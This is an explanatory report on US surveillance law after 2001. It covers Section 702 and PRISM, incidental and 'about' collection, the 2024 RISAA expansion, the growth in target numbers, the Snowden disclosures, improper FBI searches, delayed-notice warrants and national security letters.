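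Section 702, however, kept the main change of 2007: the government did not need probable cause to believe that a foreigner was a spy or a terrorist, and no judge approved the choice of target. Many targets seem to have moved quickly from individual court orders to the new system. The FISA court approved 2,371 applications for electronic surveillance in 2007 and 1,329 in 2009, a fall of 44 per cent.

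### One email account, from approval to storage

To explain how PRISM worked, PCLOB used the example of John Target, an invented foreigner who lives outside the United States and uses an American email provider to discuss terrorism with his associates.

The process begins before the NSA has heard of John. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence sign one or more certifications, which set out the categories of foreign intelligence that the agencies may seek. They send these to the FISA court with the procedures for choosing targets, protecting information about US persons and, since a 2018 change in the law, searching the stored data. The court can approve the package for up to a year. The package doesn't include John's name or address, because the judges don't approve individual targets.

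An NSA analyst then decides whether John qualifies. The analyst must reasonably believe that John is a foreigner outside the United States and expect his account to yield intelligence in one of the approved categories. In 2014, PCLOB found that analysts' written reasons did not adequately explain a target's likely intelligence value, and recommended fuller ones. The targeting rules now require a written explanation based on facts. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's targeting decisions afterwards, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

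The analyst next "tasks" a selector, here John's email address. A selector has to identify a particular account or phone line, so the NSA cannot task a word such as "bomb", or even the name "Osama bin Laden". If John uses three addresses, the analyst has to justify each one.

The FBI, acting for the NSA, sends the address to John's email provider. The company has already received a directive, a written order from the attorney general and the director of national intelligence that compels it to help. It can challenge the directive in the FISA court, and the government can ask the court to enforce it. A company that complies hands over all communications to or from the address until the government tells it to stop. Government technicians check that the data match the request before analysts can see them. If the NSA learns that John is an American or has entered the United States, it must promptly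 stop collecting his communications.

The NSA receives everything that PRISM produces. The CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyses terrorist threats for the whole government, may also receive raw data from particular accounts. Each agency stores its own copy under its own rules and can search only that copy. The FBI may receive data only on targets relevant to one of its full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 per cent of the total in 2025, according to ODNI.

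Analysts search the stored messages by name, phone number, email address or other terms. If they write a report on a conversation between John and an American, they normally replace the American's name with a phrase such as "a US person". Officials who receive the report can ask for the name. Messages that contain no intelligence can remain in the database until the agency's retention limit expires.

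### The American on the other end

Suppose John and his cousin, a US citizen in Ohio, email each other about a family wedding and a loan. The provider hands over these emails with the rest of John's messages. The NSA now holds the cousin's half of the correspondence, although no official has suspected the cousin of anything and no judge has considered the matter. This is called incidental collection, which means collecting people's communications because they were in contact with a target.

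The agencies expect this "incidental" collection. They know that targets write to Americans, and some of those messages are the ones they most want. A man in Yemen giving instructions to someone in Ohio is the kind of threat the 2001 programme was set up to find. If an analyst targets an American by mistake, the agency generally has to destroy what it collected. But the cousin's messages came from a lawful target's account, so the agencies may keep them under the minimization procedures. FBI agents could also search their copies for the cousin by name without a warrant.

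Nobody has published a reliable count of how many Americans' messages the agencies hold. In 2014 the government could not estimate the number, and PCLOB described the extent of incidental collection as "unknown and potentially large". The board listed this uncertain scale among the features that brought an otherwise lawful programme "close to the line of constitutional reasonableness". It recommended five annual counts that would give a partial picture, including the number of intercepted phone calls with one party in the United States.

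### Upstream collection and messages "about" a target

PRISM works only if the target uses an American company. If John switches to a foreign email provider, the US government cannot compel that provider to help, but his messages may still cross American cables. In upstream collection, the government compels the companies that run the cables and switches to help the NSA obtain those messages.

The companies provide only phone calls to or from a selected number. Internet traffic is harder to separate, so it passes through a filter meant to remove messages between people in the United States, and then a second screen that looks for selectors. The NSA keeps whatever passes both. In 2011 it was acquiring about 26.5 million internet "transactions" a year this way. A transaction is a unit of data that crosses the network together, and it may hold one email or many. PCLOB found in 2014 that the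 raw upstream data stayed with the NSA and that the CIA and FBI had no access to it.

For years, the second screen looked for selectors inside messages as well as in the address lines. If someone wrote "you can reach him at" and gave John's address, the NSA could collect the message even though John had neither sent nor received it. Officials called this a message "about" the target. An email that mentioned only John's name did not count, because a name is not a selector.

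Section 702 allows the government to target foreigners abroad, but two people whose email quotes a target's address might be neither foreign nor abroad. The government argued that its target was still the person whose address was quoted. The FISA court could accept this argument because FISA does not define "targeting", and it did so in a secret opinion in September 2008. PCLOB later concluded that the statute permitted this reading. Still, it was another secret interpretation of a public law, like those of "facility" and "relevant". An ordinary reader of the 2008 law would have been unlikely to guess that the government could collect an email because of an address quoted in its text.

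The practice also brought in purely domestic email. In PRISM, the target is a party to every message, so at least one end of the conversation is abroad as long as the NSA is right about where he is. An "about" message only has to mention the target's address, so both ends can be in the United States. If two colleagues in Chicago exchanged an email that quoted John's address, the only safeguard was the filter on the cable, which could fail to recognise the email as domestic if it travelled through a server in another country.

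Bundled messages caused a similar problem. If one email in a transaction was to, from or about a target, and one end of the transaction was foreign, the NSA collected the whole bundle, including emails unrelated to the target. In May 2011 the government told the FISA court that upstream collection was broader than it had said. That October Judge John Bates held that parts of the NSA's rules for handling the data violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. The agency tightened the rules and eventually deleted the upstream data it had collected before the change.

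PCLOB found that the NSA's equipment could not leave out the "about" messages without also losing many of the messages to and from targets that the agency was entitled to collect. The collection was therefore broad partly because of a technical limit and not only because the NSA wanted more data, though the result for the people in Chicago was the same.

Congress's 2018 renewal generally barred "about" collection but let the government restart it with the FISA court's approval and thirty days' notice to congressional committees. A 2024 law removed that option.

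### The purposes that Congress wrote into the law

Unlike Bush's authorisation of October 2001, Section 702 has never confined the NSA to terrorism. It allows collection to obtain "foreign intelligence information", and FISA's definition of that phrase covers:

- attacks and other grave hostile acts by a foreign power or its agents
- sabotage, international terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction
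- the secret activities of foreign intelligence services
- information about a foreign power or territory that relates to US defence, security or foreign affairs
- since 2024, the international trade in certain illegal drugs.

The item on foreign affairs is very broad. A trade official in a friendly country may pose no threat, yet what he writes about negotiations with Washington could relate to "the conduct of the foreign affairs of the United States". The test is stricter for information about a US person, which must be necessary to one of these aims, not merely related to it.

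The certifications apply the definition to specific categories. ODNI lists four that the FISA court has approved: foreign governments and related entities, counterterrorism, counterproliferation (stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction) and counternarcotics. The court approved the counternarcotics certification on 9 April 2025, after refusing a first version that February.

When PCLOB wrote in 2014, officials had confirmed the certifications on terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, but the full list was still classified. The public could read in the statute that the government was allowed to collect intelligence on foreign affairs, but could not learn from official sources how far it was using that permission.

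Priorities can also shift within a category. Every target must meet a need in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a ranking of intelligence questions that the president and the national security adviser set with advice from cabinet officials. A president can therefore shift collection toward one foreign government and away from another without a new statute, and probably without a new certification.

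This was a large and lasting expansion beyond the purpose of 2001. The collection on foreign governments and weapons did not go beyond the 2008 statute, however, because Congress had authorised it from the start. Adding the drugs category required Congress to change the law.

### What the 2024 law added

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which President Joe Biden signed on 20 April 2024, extended Section 702 for two years. It placed new restrictions on the FBI's searches but widened the programme in three ways.

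The new drugs clause covers the "international production, distribution, or financing" of synthetic drugs, opioids, cocaine and other drugs that drive overdose deaths, along with the chemicals used to make them. The clauses on terrorism, sabotage and weapons apply only to the acts of a foreign power or its agent, a term that includes terrorist groups. The drugs clause has no such condition, so it can cover a chemical broker with no link to a state or an armed group. The government could arguably have targeted some traffickers already under the language on security and foreign affairs, but the amendment made that argument unnecessary. Under the 2025 certification, only the CIA and NSA may acquire the resulting data for their own use.

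RISAA also widened the range of companies that the government can compel to help. The earlier definition covered phone carriers, email and messaging services, cloud storage firms, and other communication providers with access to people's messages. The new one adds any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. As written, that could include a firm that houses or maintains other companies' servers and never handles a customer's message. Congress excluded businesses that serve primarily as hotels or restaurants, as well as homes and community facilities, which the wording might otherwise have covered. The new definition did not change whom the NSA may target, but it increased the number of places where the agency may be able to obtain a target's messages. A Senate bill introduced in the Congress that began in 2025 would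 narrow the definition again.

The third addition lets officials search data the agencies already hold to vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States, a power also noted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The agencies normally need specific facts suggesting that a search will find foreign intelligence, but they run a vetting search because someone has asked to enter the country. Records collected to follow selected targets can therefore be used to screen people whom nobody suspects.

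### The growth in targets

The government published no figures for the number of people or groups targeted under Section 702 in its first years. The first published figure covered 2013 and appeared in June 2014, a year after the Snowden disclosures.

| Year | Estimated targets | Change |
|---|---:|---|
| 2013 | 89,138 | First published figure |
| 2023 | 268,590 | Three times the 2013 figure |
| 2024 | 291,824 | Up 9 per cent in a year |
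| 2025 | 349,823 | Up 20 per cent in a year |

The number of targets almost quadrupled in twelve years. Between 2013 and 2023 it grew by an average of about 12 per cent a year, so the 2025 increase was unusually large. For comparison, the government had an estimated 606 targets in 2025 under the parts of FISA that still require probable cause and an individual court order.

ODNI attributes changes in the figures to operational priorities, world events, technical capabilities, targets' behaviour and changes in the telecommunications industry. These explanations are too general to test, and ODNI says it often cannot name the factors without revealing secrets. The number has risen every year since ODNI began reporting it except 2020, probably in part because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The jump in 2025 coincided with the first months of drugs collection, but ODNI does not give separate figures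 for each certification, so nobody outside the government can tell how much of the increase came from drugs collection.

The counting method makes the totals harder to interpret. ODNI counts each selector as a separate target unless the agencies know that several belong to the same person or group. A man with an email account, two phone numbers and a messaging account might therefore count as four targets until an analyst connects them. ODNI says it counts this way to avoid understating the number of people under surveillance. If people have opened more accounts since 2013, some of the growth comes from additional accounts rather than additional people. But a target can also be an organisation, so one entry may represent many individuals. The totals do not measure how many messages were collected, nor do they directly measure how many Americans were in contact with the targets.

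Even with these uncertainties, a fourfold increase is hard to explain by counting alone. But the growth did not extend to the FBI, which received data on 3.67 per cent of targets in 2024 (roughly 10,700) and 3.02 per cent in 2025 (roughly 10,600). Almost all of the 58,000 targets added in 2025 were therefore people whose messages the FBI did not receive in raw form.

### The case that this was lawful growth

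Defenders of Section 702 object to any comparison with the bulk collection of phone records. ODNI stresses that the law requires a separate decision on each target and that "bulk collection is not permitted". An analyst has to name an account and give reasons for choosing it, which nobody at the NSA had to do for the millions of Americans whose call records it held. They argue that each of the 349,823 targets reflects a decision that somebody can check, and that the total is small compared with the billions of people who use the internet.

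They also point out that Congress chose the broader aims in public. PCLOB noted that legislators had openly debated the statute and that the text sets out the programme's basic structure. It found that the law clearly authorised PRISM and saw no evidence of intentional abuse. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, who had dissented from the board's call to end the phone records programme, wrote separately to stress the board's conclusion that the core of Section 702 was lawful and extremely valuable. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026).

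The argument about openness is persuasive when applied to PRISM's purposes. In 2024, opponents of surveillance of drug traffickers could read the bill and lobby against it, which nobody could do in 2006 when the FISA court accepted the government's reading of "relevant". The argument is weaker when applied to the methods. Congress did not spell out "about" collection in 2008, and voters had no target figures when Congress renewed the law in December 2012. Individual targeting limits whose accounts the NSA collects from, but not how many people it may target, and the NSA chooses the targets even though it is also the agency that wants the intelligence.

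Congress also gave Section 702 a sunset, an expiry date that forces legislators to reconsider the law. They renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2026 they failed to agree on another long extension, and the law expired on 12 June.

Collection continued because the expiring law keeps existing certifications in force until they run out. The FISA court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on the programme. A similar gap occurred in 2008 after the Protect America Act expired. Yahoo refused to comply with a directive, and the court ordered it to obey.

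The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026) reported in November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore the law before newly elected members took their seats, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics were holding out for major reforms. If Congress passes nothing by March, the government will generally have to return to the pre-2007 system, applying to the FISA court and showing probable cause for each target.

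## What did the Snowden disclosures establish, and what stayed disputed?

Congress could use target counts and court opinions in its 2026 debate over Section 702 largely because Edward Snowden had copied a large number of secret documents more than a decade earlier. He began downloading them in April 2012 while working for the contractor Dell, and in March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, in Hawaii, to get access to more. He gave the files to journalists, including Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Barton Gellman, and newspapers published a selection over the following years. Some of the documents left little room for dispute, but others were internal slides written for people who already knew the systems, and outsiders misread several of them.

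### The Verizon order

The Guardian published the first document on 5 June 2013. It was a FISA court order requiring a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA, every day, the records of all calls within the United States or between the United States and abroad. The order ran from 25 April to 19 July, according to EFF, a digital rights group. It was signed by Roger Vinson, the judge who in 2007 had refused to interpret the word "facility" broadly. Without the leak, the order could have stayed secret until 2038, the declassification date given in a trade-press article, *NSA collecting Verizon call data says report*.

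A signed court order is much better evidence than a slide, and the government confirmed this one within a day. In ODNI's *DNI Statement on Recent Unauthorized Disclosures of Classified Information* (2013), James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, acknowledged the order and defended collection he called "broad in scope". Senator Dianne Feinstein said the same day that the order was a routine renewal of a seven-year-old arrangement. So the public knew that bulk collection existed, that judges had approved it, and roughly when it began.

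The order named only Verizon Business Network Services, a detail that later mattered a good deal in court, and the companies removed mobile phone locations from the records. Some early readings overstated the order's scope. EFF, for example, took it to cover every Verizon customer and to include the phone's location.

### "Directly from the servers"

On 6 June The Guardian and The Washington Post published parts of a 41-slide NSA training presentation on PRISM. The slides referred to "collection directly from the servers" of major American internet companies (MacTech, 2013). Reporters took this to mean that the NSA could access the companies' servers whenever it liked. SiliconANGLE's *NSA Secretly Mining Data From Google, Apple, Facebook & Others* (2013), for example, described "massive, warrantless" surveillance of nine companies' users.

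The companies immediately denied it. In a statement reproduced in iphonewalle's *Intelligence Program Gives US Government Direct Access to Customer Data* (2013), Apple said it had never heard of PRISM and added, "We do not provide any government agency with direct access to our servers." Two days later Clapper issued a fact sheet, reproduced in Lawfare's *DNI Statement on "Facts on the Collection of Intelligence"* (2013). According to the fact sheet, the government "does not unilaterally obtain information from the servers", and companies supply data knowingly, in response to a written directive. Gizmodo thought this flatly contradicted the slide.

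The phrase "directly from the servers" probably didn't mean that the NSA had direct access to company servers. A second slide from the same presentation set PRISM beside upstream collection from cables. In that comparison, the phrase identifies the data's source and leaves open who operates the equipment. PCLOB's account a year later, based on classified briefings, agreed with the fact sheet. The popular belief that NSA analysts searched Google's or Apple's servers by themselves was wrong.

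The denials were also imprecise. "PRISM" was an internal government name, so Apple could comply with directives for months without hearing the name. Apple also said that any agency wanting customer data must get a court order, but under Section 702, judges do not issue orders for individual accounts.

It is harder to establish how automatic the handover was. The Post soon revised its story, citing another classified report that described NSA staff sending instructions to equipment at "company-controlled locations". Gallagher (2013), in *The NSA's Prism & its Capabilities*, pointed out that a "separate, secure portal", the arrangement then under discussion, could carry live communications as well as stored files. A slide published later that month supported this point, indicating that the NSA could learn immediately when a target logged on at some companies.

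The slides also did not make clear how much data a single request could cover. In July 2014 the journalist Ambinder, in *The incidental surveillance state*, was still asking whether Microsoft might be handing over every message from its Russian customers. PCLOB's report had ruled that out earlier that month, because requests are made for individual accounts.

### The documents on collection abroad

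Many of the later stories concerned collection outside the United States, where the NSA mostly works under Executive Order 12333, without FISA court oversight. On 21 June The Guardian reported that GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, was tapping transatlantic cables and storing content for three days and metadata for thirty. GCHQ shared the results with the NSA.

In October the Post reported that the NSA was collecting people's online address books in bulk, which senior intelligence officials confirmed to the paper. On a typical day in 2012 the NSA took in more than 440,000 from email accounts, according to MPR News' *NSA gathering millions of contact lists from personal emails* (2013), and analysts used them to map relationships between targets. The story showed that the NSA could collect Americans' contacts in bulk without the court orders it needed at home, because Americans' data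 also crosses foreign cables.

On 30 October the Post described MUSCULAR, a joint operation in which GCHQ and the NSA tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. According to one NSA document, it produced 181 million new records in thirty days. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, replied that the agency had no authority to enter American companies' servers, but this did not address a tap on the cables between data centres. The fear behind the "direct access" story was that the NSA was taking Google's data without Google's knowledge. That was wrong about PRISM but much closer to the truth about MUSCULAR.

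The Washington Post reported in March 2014 that a programme called MYSTIC could go beyond metadata and record every phone call in an entire country, keeping the audio for thirty days. The Intercept later named the Bahamas as one such country.

Other claims about foreign surveillance were weaker. Le Monde reported in October 2013 that the NSA had collected some 70 million French phone records in a month, based on a chart of totals by country. American officials said French intelligence had collected the data outside France and shared it with the NSA. Later reporting on similar charts for other countries supported their account. Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The White House promised not to monitor her but would not say whether it had done so in the past, and German prosecutors dropped their investigation in 2015 for lack of evidence that would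 stand up in court.

### The Washington Post's sample of intercepted conversations

Most of the leaked documents described systems, but in July 2014 the Post published a study of what one part of the collection contained. Snowden had given the paper about 160,000 email and instant-message conversations and 7,900 other documents, taken from more than 11,000 online accounts between 2009 and 2012. NSA officials had earlier said that he had no access to such material, and Mother Jones (2014) called that statement a lie. Gellman, Julie Tate and Ashkan Soltani spent four months on the files and found that 89 per cent of the account holders were not targets.

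That is about eight other accounts for every targeted one. Wittes (2014), in *A Quick Read of the Post's Latest NSA Story*, thought the headline figure unsurprising, since anyone under surveillance talks to many people who are not. He was more troubled by the contents, which included medical records, love letters, school transcripts and pictures of children in the bath. Nearly half the files contained details that the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans. Its analysts had masked more than 65,000 such references, but the reporters found nearly 900 unmasked email addresses that they could strongly link to people in the United States.

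The same files contained clearly valuable intelligence, including information on a secret overseas nuclear project. Tracking more than 50 alias accounts had led to the 2011 capture in Pakistan of a bomb builder and a suspect in the 2002 Bali bombing.

The files are a seriously limited sample, though, because they were what Snowden could obtain, not a random draw from the NSA's databases. Gellman told Ambinder that analysts in Hawaii had already evaluated everything in them and masked American identities by hand. He thought the raw collection would have shown an even larger share of bystanders and many more Americans. Ambinder added that nobody knew how much came from each of PRISM, upstream collection and ordinary FISA orders. The study also counted accounts, and one person may have dozens. It is good evidence that the NSA kept a great deal of irrelevant private material even after review,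 but it can't support an estimate of how many Americans Section 702 affects.

### Lawsuits, notices and encryption

In his statement of 6 June, Clapper also ordered the release of information about Section 215, and over the following months the government published FISA court opinions that it had kept secret for years. The leak added to pressure from EFF and the ACLU, which were already suing for some of the records. Officials still decided what to black out, but PCLOB's report on Section 702 contains many facts that the agencies declassified at the board's request after the leak.

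The effect on lawsuits was more direct. To sue in federal court, a person must show a concrete injury of their own, a requirement called standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, decided on 26 February 2013, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they regularly spoke to foreigners who were likely targets. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four, holding that the plaintiffs were only speculating that the government would intercept their communications. Because targets are secret, hardly anyone could have offered stronger proof.

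About three months later, the Verizon order supplied that kind of proof for the phone records. The ACLU sued six days after the order's publication. Because it was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the order, the Second Circuit could rule on the programme in 2015. The *Klayman* plaintiffs, who used Verizon Wireless, a different subsidiary, had no equivalent document and lost on appeal.

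Challenges to Section 702 were less successful. In 2017 an appeals court let Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, pursue a case against upstream collection. The same court ended the case in 2021 because the government would have had to reveal state secrets to defend itself.

Criminal defendants had a different route to challenge surveillance, because prosecutors who use evidence obtained or derived from FISA surveillance must tell the defendant. In the *Amnesty* case, the government had assured the Supreme Court that defendants were notified in Section 702 cases. But the Justice Department had notified no one, because it interpreted "derived" narrowly. It changed its practice after the solicitor general objected, and sent the first notice in October 2013 to Jamshid Muhtorov, a refugee from Uzbekistan charged in Colorado. Snowden deserves only part of the credit, since defence lawyers had begun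 asking questions after Feinstein mentioned several Section 702 cases in a speech in December 2012.

One man who received a late notice, Agron Hasbajrami, had already pleaded guilty to a terrorism charge in Brooklyn. His challenge led a judge to rule in 2024 that the government needs a warrant, or a recognised exception, to search Section 702 data for an American's messages. Just Security, a national security law website, has published opposing views on whether that ruling is an outlier.

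After the MUSCULAR story, Google and Yahoo hurried to encrypt the traffic between their data centres. This blocked the tap but did not affect PRISM, because the companies still held readable copies. End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp extended to all its users in 2016, gives the keys only to the sender and the recipient, so the company has no readable message to hand over. Clapper complained that year that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by about seven years, which privacy advocates would count as a benefit.

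### Damage and whistleblowing

Alexander said soon after the leak that it had caused "irreversible and significant damage", according to OPB's *A decade on, Edward Snowden remains in Russia* (2023). In September 2016, after a two-year review, the House intelligence committee unanimously endorsed a report that found Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents and caused "tremendous damage" to national security. The committee said most of the files had nothing to do with individual privacy and many concerned military and defence programmes.

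Outsiders cannot check much of this. The committee blacked out most of its evidence of harm, and its staff did not interview people who might testify at a trial. The 1.5 million figure covers everything the committee believed Snowden removed, whereas newspapers published only a small part. Wittes argued, without relying on classified evidence, that Snowden himself committed "a huge civil liberties violation" by giving the Post thousands of people's private conversations.

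The committee also concluded that Snowden was not a whistleblower, because he could have gone to his superiors, an inspector general or Congress. Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten colleagues and officials. The NSA found one relevant email, from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers whether an executive order can override a statute. In 2016, VICE presented further documents as proof that he had tried to raise concerns, but Hennessey (2016), a former NSA lawyer, judged in *VICE's Vice* that they did not prove this.

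The argument about Snowden's emails may matter less than it seems for the phone records programme. Internal channels exist to report breaches of the rules, but the officials in charge believed the rules allowed the programme. Judges had repeatedly approved it, and the intelligence committees knew of it. An inspector general who received a complaint would have found a valid court order. Outsiders had also failed to get the government's interpretation of Section 215 released. The New York Times and the ACLU sued for documents on it in 2011, but in 2012 a judge let the government withhold a key report. Opponents could not challenge the interpretation in court until somebody made it public, and no internal channel led to publication.

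That reasoning doesn't apply to everything Snowden took. PCLOB had already listed Section 702 for review in March 2013, so some official account of PRISM might have appeared without him. Spying on foreign governments is the NSA's ordinary job and didn't depend on a secret interpretation of an American statute. Eric Holder, who was attorney general when the government charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed "a public service" by starting the debate but should still be punished.

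### Snowden's legal position

In June 2013 the Justice Department charged Snowden with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act of 1917, and he could face up to thirty years in prison if convicted of all three, according to Fortune (2017). He had flown from Hawaii to Hong Kong and then to Moscow, where he was stranded after the United States cancelled his passport. Courts have not allowed Espionage Act defendants to argue that a disclosure served the public, and Snowden has said he would return if a jury could hear that defence. In August 2020 President Donald Trump said he would consider a pardon (Israel Hayom, *Trump mulls pardon for NSA whistleblower leaker Edward Snowden*, 2020), but he left office without granting one. In a separate civil case in 2020, a court awarded the government more than $5 million from Snowden's memoir and speeches.

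Russia made Snowden a citizen in September 2022. The State Department said he should come home and "face justice as any other American citizen would", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Rather curious timing': Russia grants citizenship to Edward Snowden*. He has never stood trial. He was still living in Moscow in October 2026, when his lawyer said that Snowden's wife and children were applying for Russian citizenship, according to Lenta.ru's *Адвокат рассказал о получении российского гражданства женой и детьми Сноудена* (2026).

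## Was the data used for purposes other than terrorism and foreign intelligence?

Snowden's documents mostly described how the NSA collected information. They contained much less about how people investigating ordinary crime used that information, or the other powers that Congress granted after the 2001 attacks. FBI agents searched Section 702 data for evidence of crimes unrelated to terrorism. Investigators used the Patriot Act's secret-search provision mostly in drug cases. The FBI obtained phone and bank records by letter, without asking a judge, and drug agents received intelligence leads and then hid where they came from. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has also directed counterterrorism task forces towards immigration enforcement and left-wing political groups.

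### FBI searches of Section 702 data

The FBI is both a police force and an intelligence agency, so until April 2024 its agents could search their copies of Section 702 messages for evidence of any crime as well as for foreign intelligence. A search for a particular American, called a US-person query, did not require a warrant and could return messages that the NSA had collected incidentally.

The agent did need a reason to search. As ODNI describes the standard, the agent must intend to find the permitted kind of information and have specific facts suggesting that the search is likely to find it. Checking a name just in case something turns up therefore breaks the rule. The search must also avoid bringing up other material unnecessarily.

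In an opinion written in April 2022 and released on 19 May 2023, Judge Rudolph Contreras of the FISA court described how often this had happened. FBI staff misused the database more than 278,000 times in 2020 and early 2021, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023), although one of the practices Contreras described began in 2016. His examples included the following.

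| Whom the FBI searched for | Number | Reason and problem |
|---|---:|---|
| People arrested during protests and unrest, 30 May to 18 June 2020 | 133 people | To look for counterterrorism information; the court papers are heavily redacted |
| Possible informants, mid-2020 | 656 searches | To look for damaging information, with no reason to expect any |
| Presumed Americans, after the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021 | 23,132 searches | To look for foreign influence, with no sign of it for the terms used |
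| Donors to a congressional campaign | More than 19,000 donors | To look for foreign influence; only eight identifiers had sufficient ties to it |
| Victims, relatives, witnesses and suspects in police homicide reports, 2016 to 2020 | Not given | To look for evidence of crime, with no reasonable basis to expect it |

The examples with numbers add up to about 43,000 searches, less than a sixth of the total, so the public knows little about the rest. In the largest examples, analysts gave a foreign intelligence reason, a permitted purpose, but lacked the facts to support it. Looking for evidence of a murder was also permitted at the time, but the homicide searches broke the rule because agents had no grounds to think that a murder victim's name would appear in messages collected from foreigners abroad.

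FBI officials blamed a misunderstanding between their staff and Justice Department lawyers. "There was confusion historically about what the query standard was," one told reporters. This is partly believable because the search software used to include Section 702 data automatically in agents' searches, so some agents may not have thought about that data at all. But confusion does not fully explain the searches. In the homicide cases, the FBI defended its practice, arguing that a search was reasonably likely to find evidence of crime simply because the person had been killed. That standard is much looser than the one Justice Department lawyers applied.

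The FBI also had several years to clear up the confusion. An official compliance review dated 2016 recorded that the bureau had given staff extra training on the search rules, and the bureau revised some of those rules after further violations in 2017. The FISA court nevertheless reported thousands more improper searches in 2018, according to CDT's *Internal Procedures Will Not Fix FISA 702* (2023), a briefing by a digital rights group. One set of searches covered more than 70,000 people with access to FBI systems and buildings. Others covered people who had reported crimes or offered tips.

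A second opinion, from April 2023, described searches for a US senator, a state senator and a state judge. EPIC's *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Improperly Searched for U.S. Senator* (2023) reports that the judge had complained to the FBI about alleged civil rights violations by a local police chief. In the same opinion, the court found that the FBI's compliance had improved, which the government stressed in ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2023 FISA Section 702 Certifications* (2023). The FBI's searches for Americans also fell by more than 90 per cent.

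It is hard to tell how much private material FBI staff read as a result. Contreras noted that nobody opened any raw Section 702 messages after the 23,132 searches related to 6 January. The Anchorage Daily News could not establish what the FBI did with any results from its searches for the donors and the people arrested in 2020. The bureau receives raw data on only a small share of targets (3.02 per cent in 2025), so most searches for people with no foreign connections probably find nothing. However, the small share does not restrict whose names analysts can enter.

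The examples show that FBI staff repeatedly used a foreign intelligence database to check people involved in domestic politics. These included people arrested during the protests over George Floyd's killing and others the FBI connected to 6 January. Because the searches covered both groups, the examples do not on their own support the argument by Republicans in Congress that the FBI was biased against conservatives.

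Since April 2024, the law has banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, with two exceptions. Agents may search to deal with a threat of death or serious injury, and to find material the government must preserve or disclose in a court case. In the year to November 2025, the FBI ran 1,081 searches under the disclosure exception, up from 113 the year before, and looked at the results of 245. Some of these searches can help defendants, because prosecutors must hand over evidence that favours the defence. The FBI reported no searches under the exception for threats.

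The FBI must also report how often Section 702 data leads it to open an ordinary criminal investigation of an American whom it does not consider a national security threat. ODNI reports zero such investigations for 2023, 2024 and 2025. These figures postdate the improper searches that Contreras described, so they do not show what happened in 2020, but they suggest that the data has recently been a negligible source of new criminal cases.

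### Delayed-notice warrants

Police who search a property with a warrant normally have to tell the owner at the time. Section 213 of the Patriot Act lets federal agents delay that notice. With a delayed-notice warrant, often called a "sneak and peek" warrant, agents can enter a house while the owner is away, look around or take photographs, and reveal the search weeks later. A judge must still find probable cause and agree that immediate notice could do harm, for example by causing a suspect to flee or destroy evidence.

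The provision for sneak-and-peek warrants has never been limited to terrorism and covers every federal crime. Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* quotes a passage that gives the range as weapons of mass destruction to student loan cases. Congress required annual figures on these warrants, so their use is much better documented than most surveillance.

| Fiscal year | Requests or warrants | For drugs | For terrorism |
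|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76 per cent) | 37 (0.9 per cent) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 (75 per cent) | 31 (0.5 per cent) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84 per cent) | 51 (0.5 per cent) |
| 2020 | Close to 20,000 | More than 70 per cent | Fewer than 250 |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 72 per cent | No more than 5 per cent |

The figures for 2010 to 2013 come from official reports that EFF compiled, and those for 2020 from the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20*. U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* lists only the three most common types of crime: drugs, fraud (6 per cent) and weapons (5 per cent). Terrorism therefore accounted for at most 5 per cent, and the earlier figures suggest that its share was far smaller. Drugs accounted for 71 per cent in fiscal 2022, according to U.S. Courts.

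The totals are not fully comparable because the early ones appear to include requests to extend a delay that a judge had already allowed, while those for 2020 and 2023 count only new warrants. With the more than 10,000 extensions that judges approved in 2020, that year's total is about 30,000, over seven times the 2010 figure.

Judges rarely refuse these requests. In fiscal 2023 they turned down 73 of 16,987, or 0.4 per cent. Agents may apply only when they have a good case, but the high approval rate shows that requiring a judge's approval has not kept the numbers small. The most common delay was 30 days, and when agents asked for longer, judges usually gave them another 90.

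Critics see these figures as proof that the government used the fear of terrorism to obtain a general police power. EFF argues that investigators turned an exceptional measure into an everyday tool. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, replied in 2005 that Section 213 had only put an existing practice into law. Some courts had allowed delayed notice before 2001, although the Congressional Research Service describes the law at the time as uncertain. Both sides have a point. The warrants have had little to do with terrorism, but the text of the October 2001 bill plainly covered drug cases.

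### National security letters

A national security letter is a written demand for records that the FBI can send without a judge's approval. The FBI can use one to get a customer's phone records from a phone company, financial records from a bank, or credit information from a credit agency, but not the content of calls or emails. The recipient is usually forbidden to tell the customer.

Before 2001, the FBI could issue these letters only if it had specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent, and a senior official at headquarters generally had to sign them. Section 505 of the Patriot Act required only that the records be relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or spying, and it let the heads of the FBI's field offices sign. The FBI could now ask for the records of people it did not suspect, such as everyone a suspect had telephoned.

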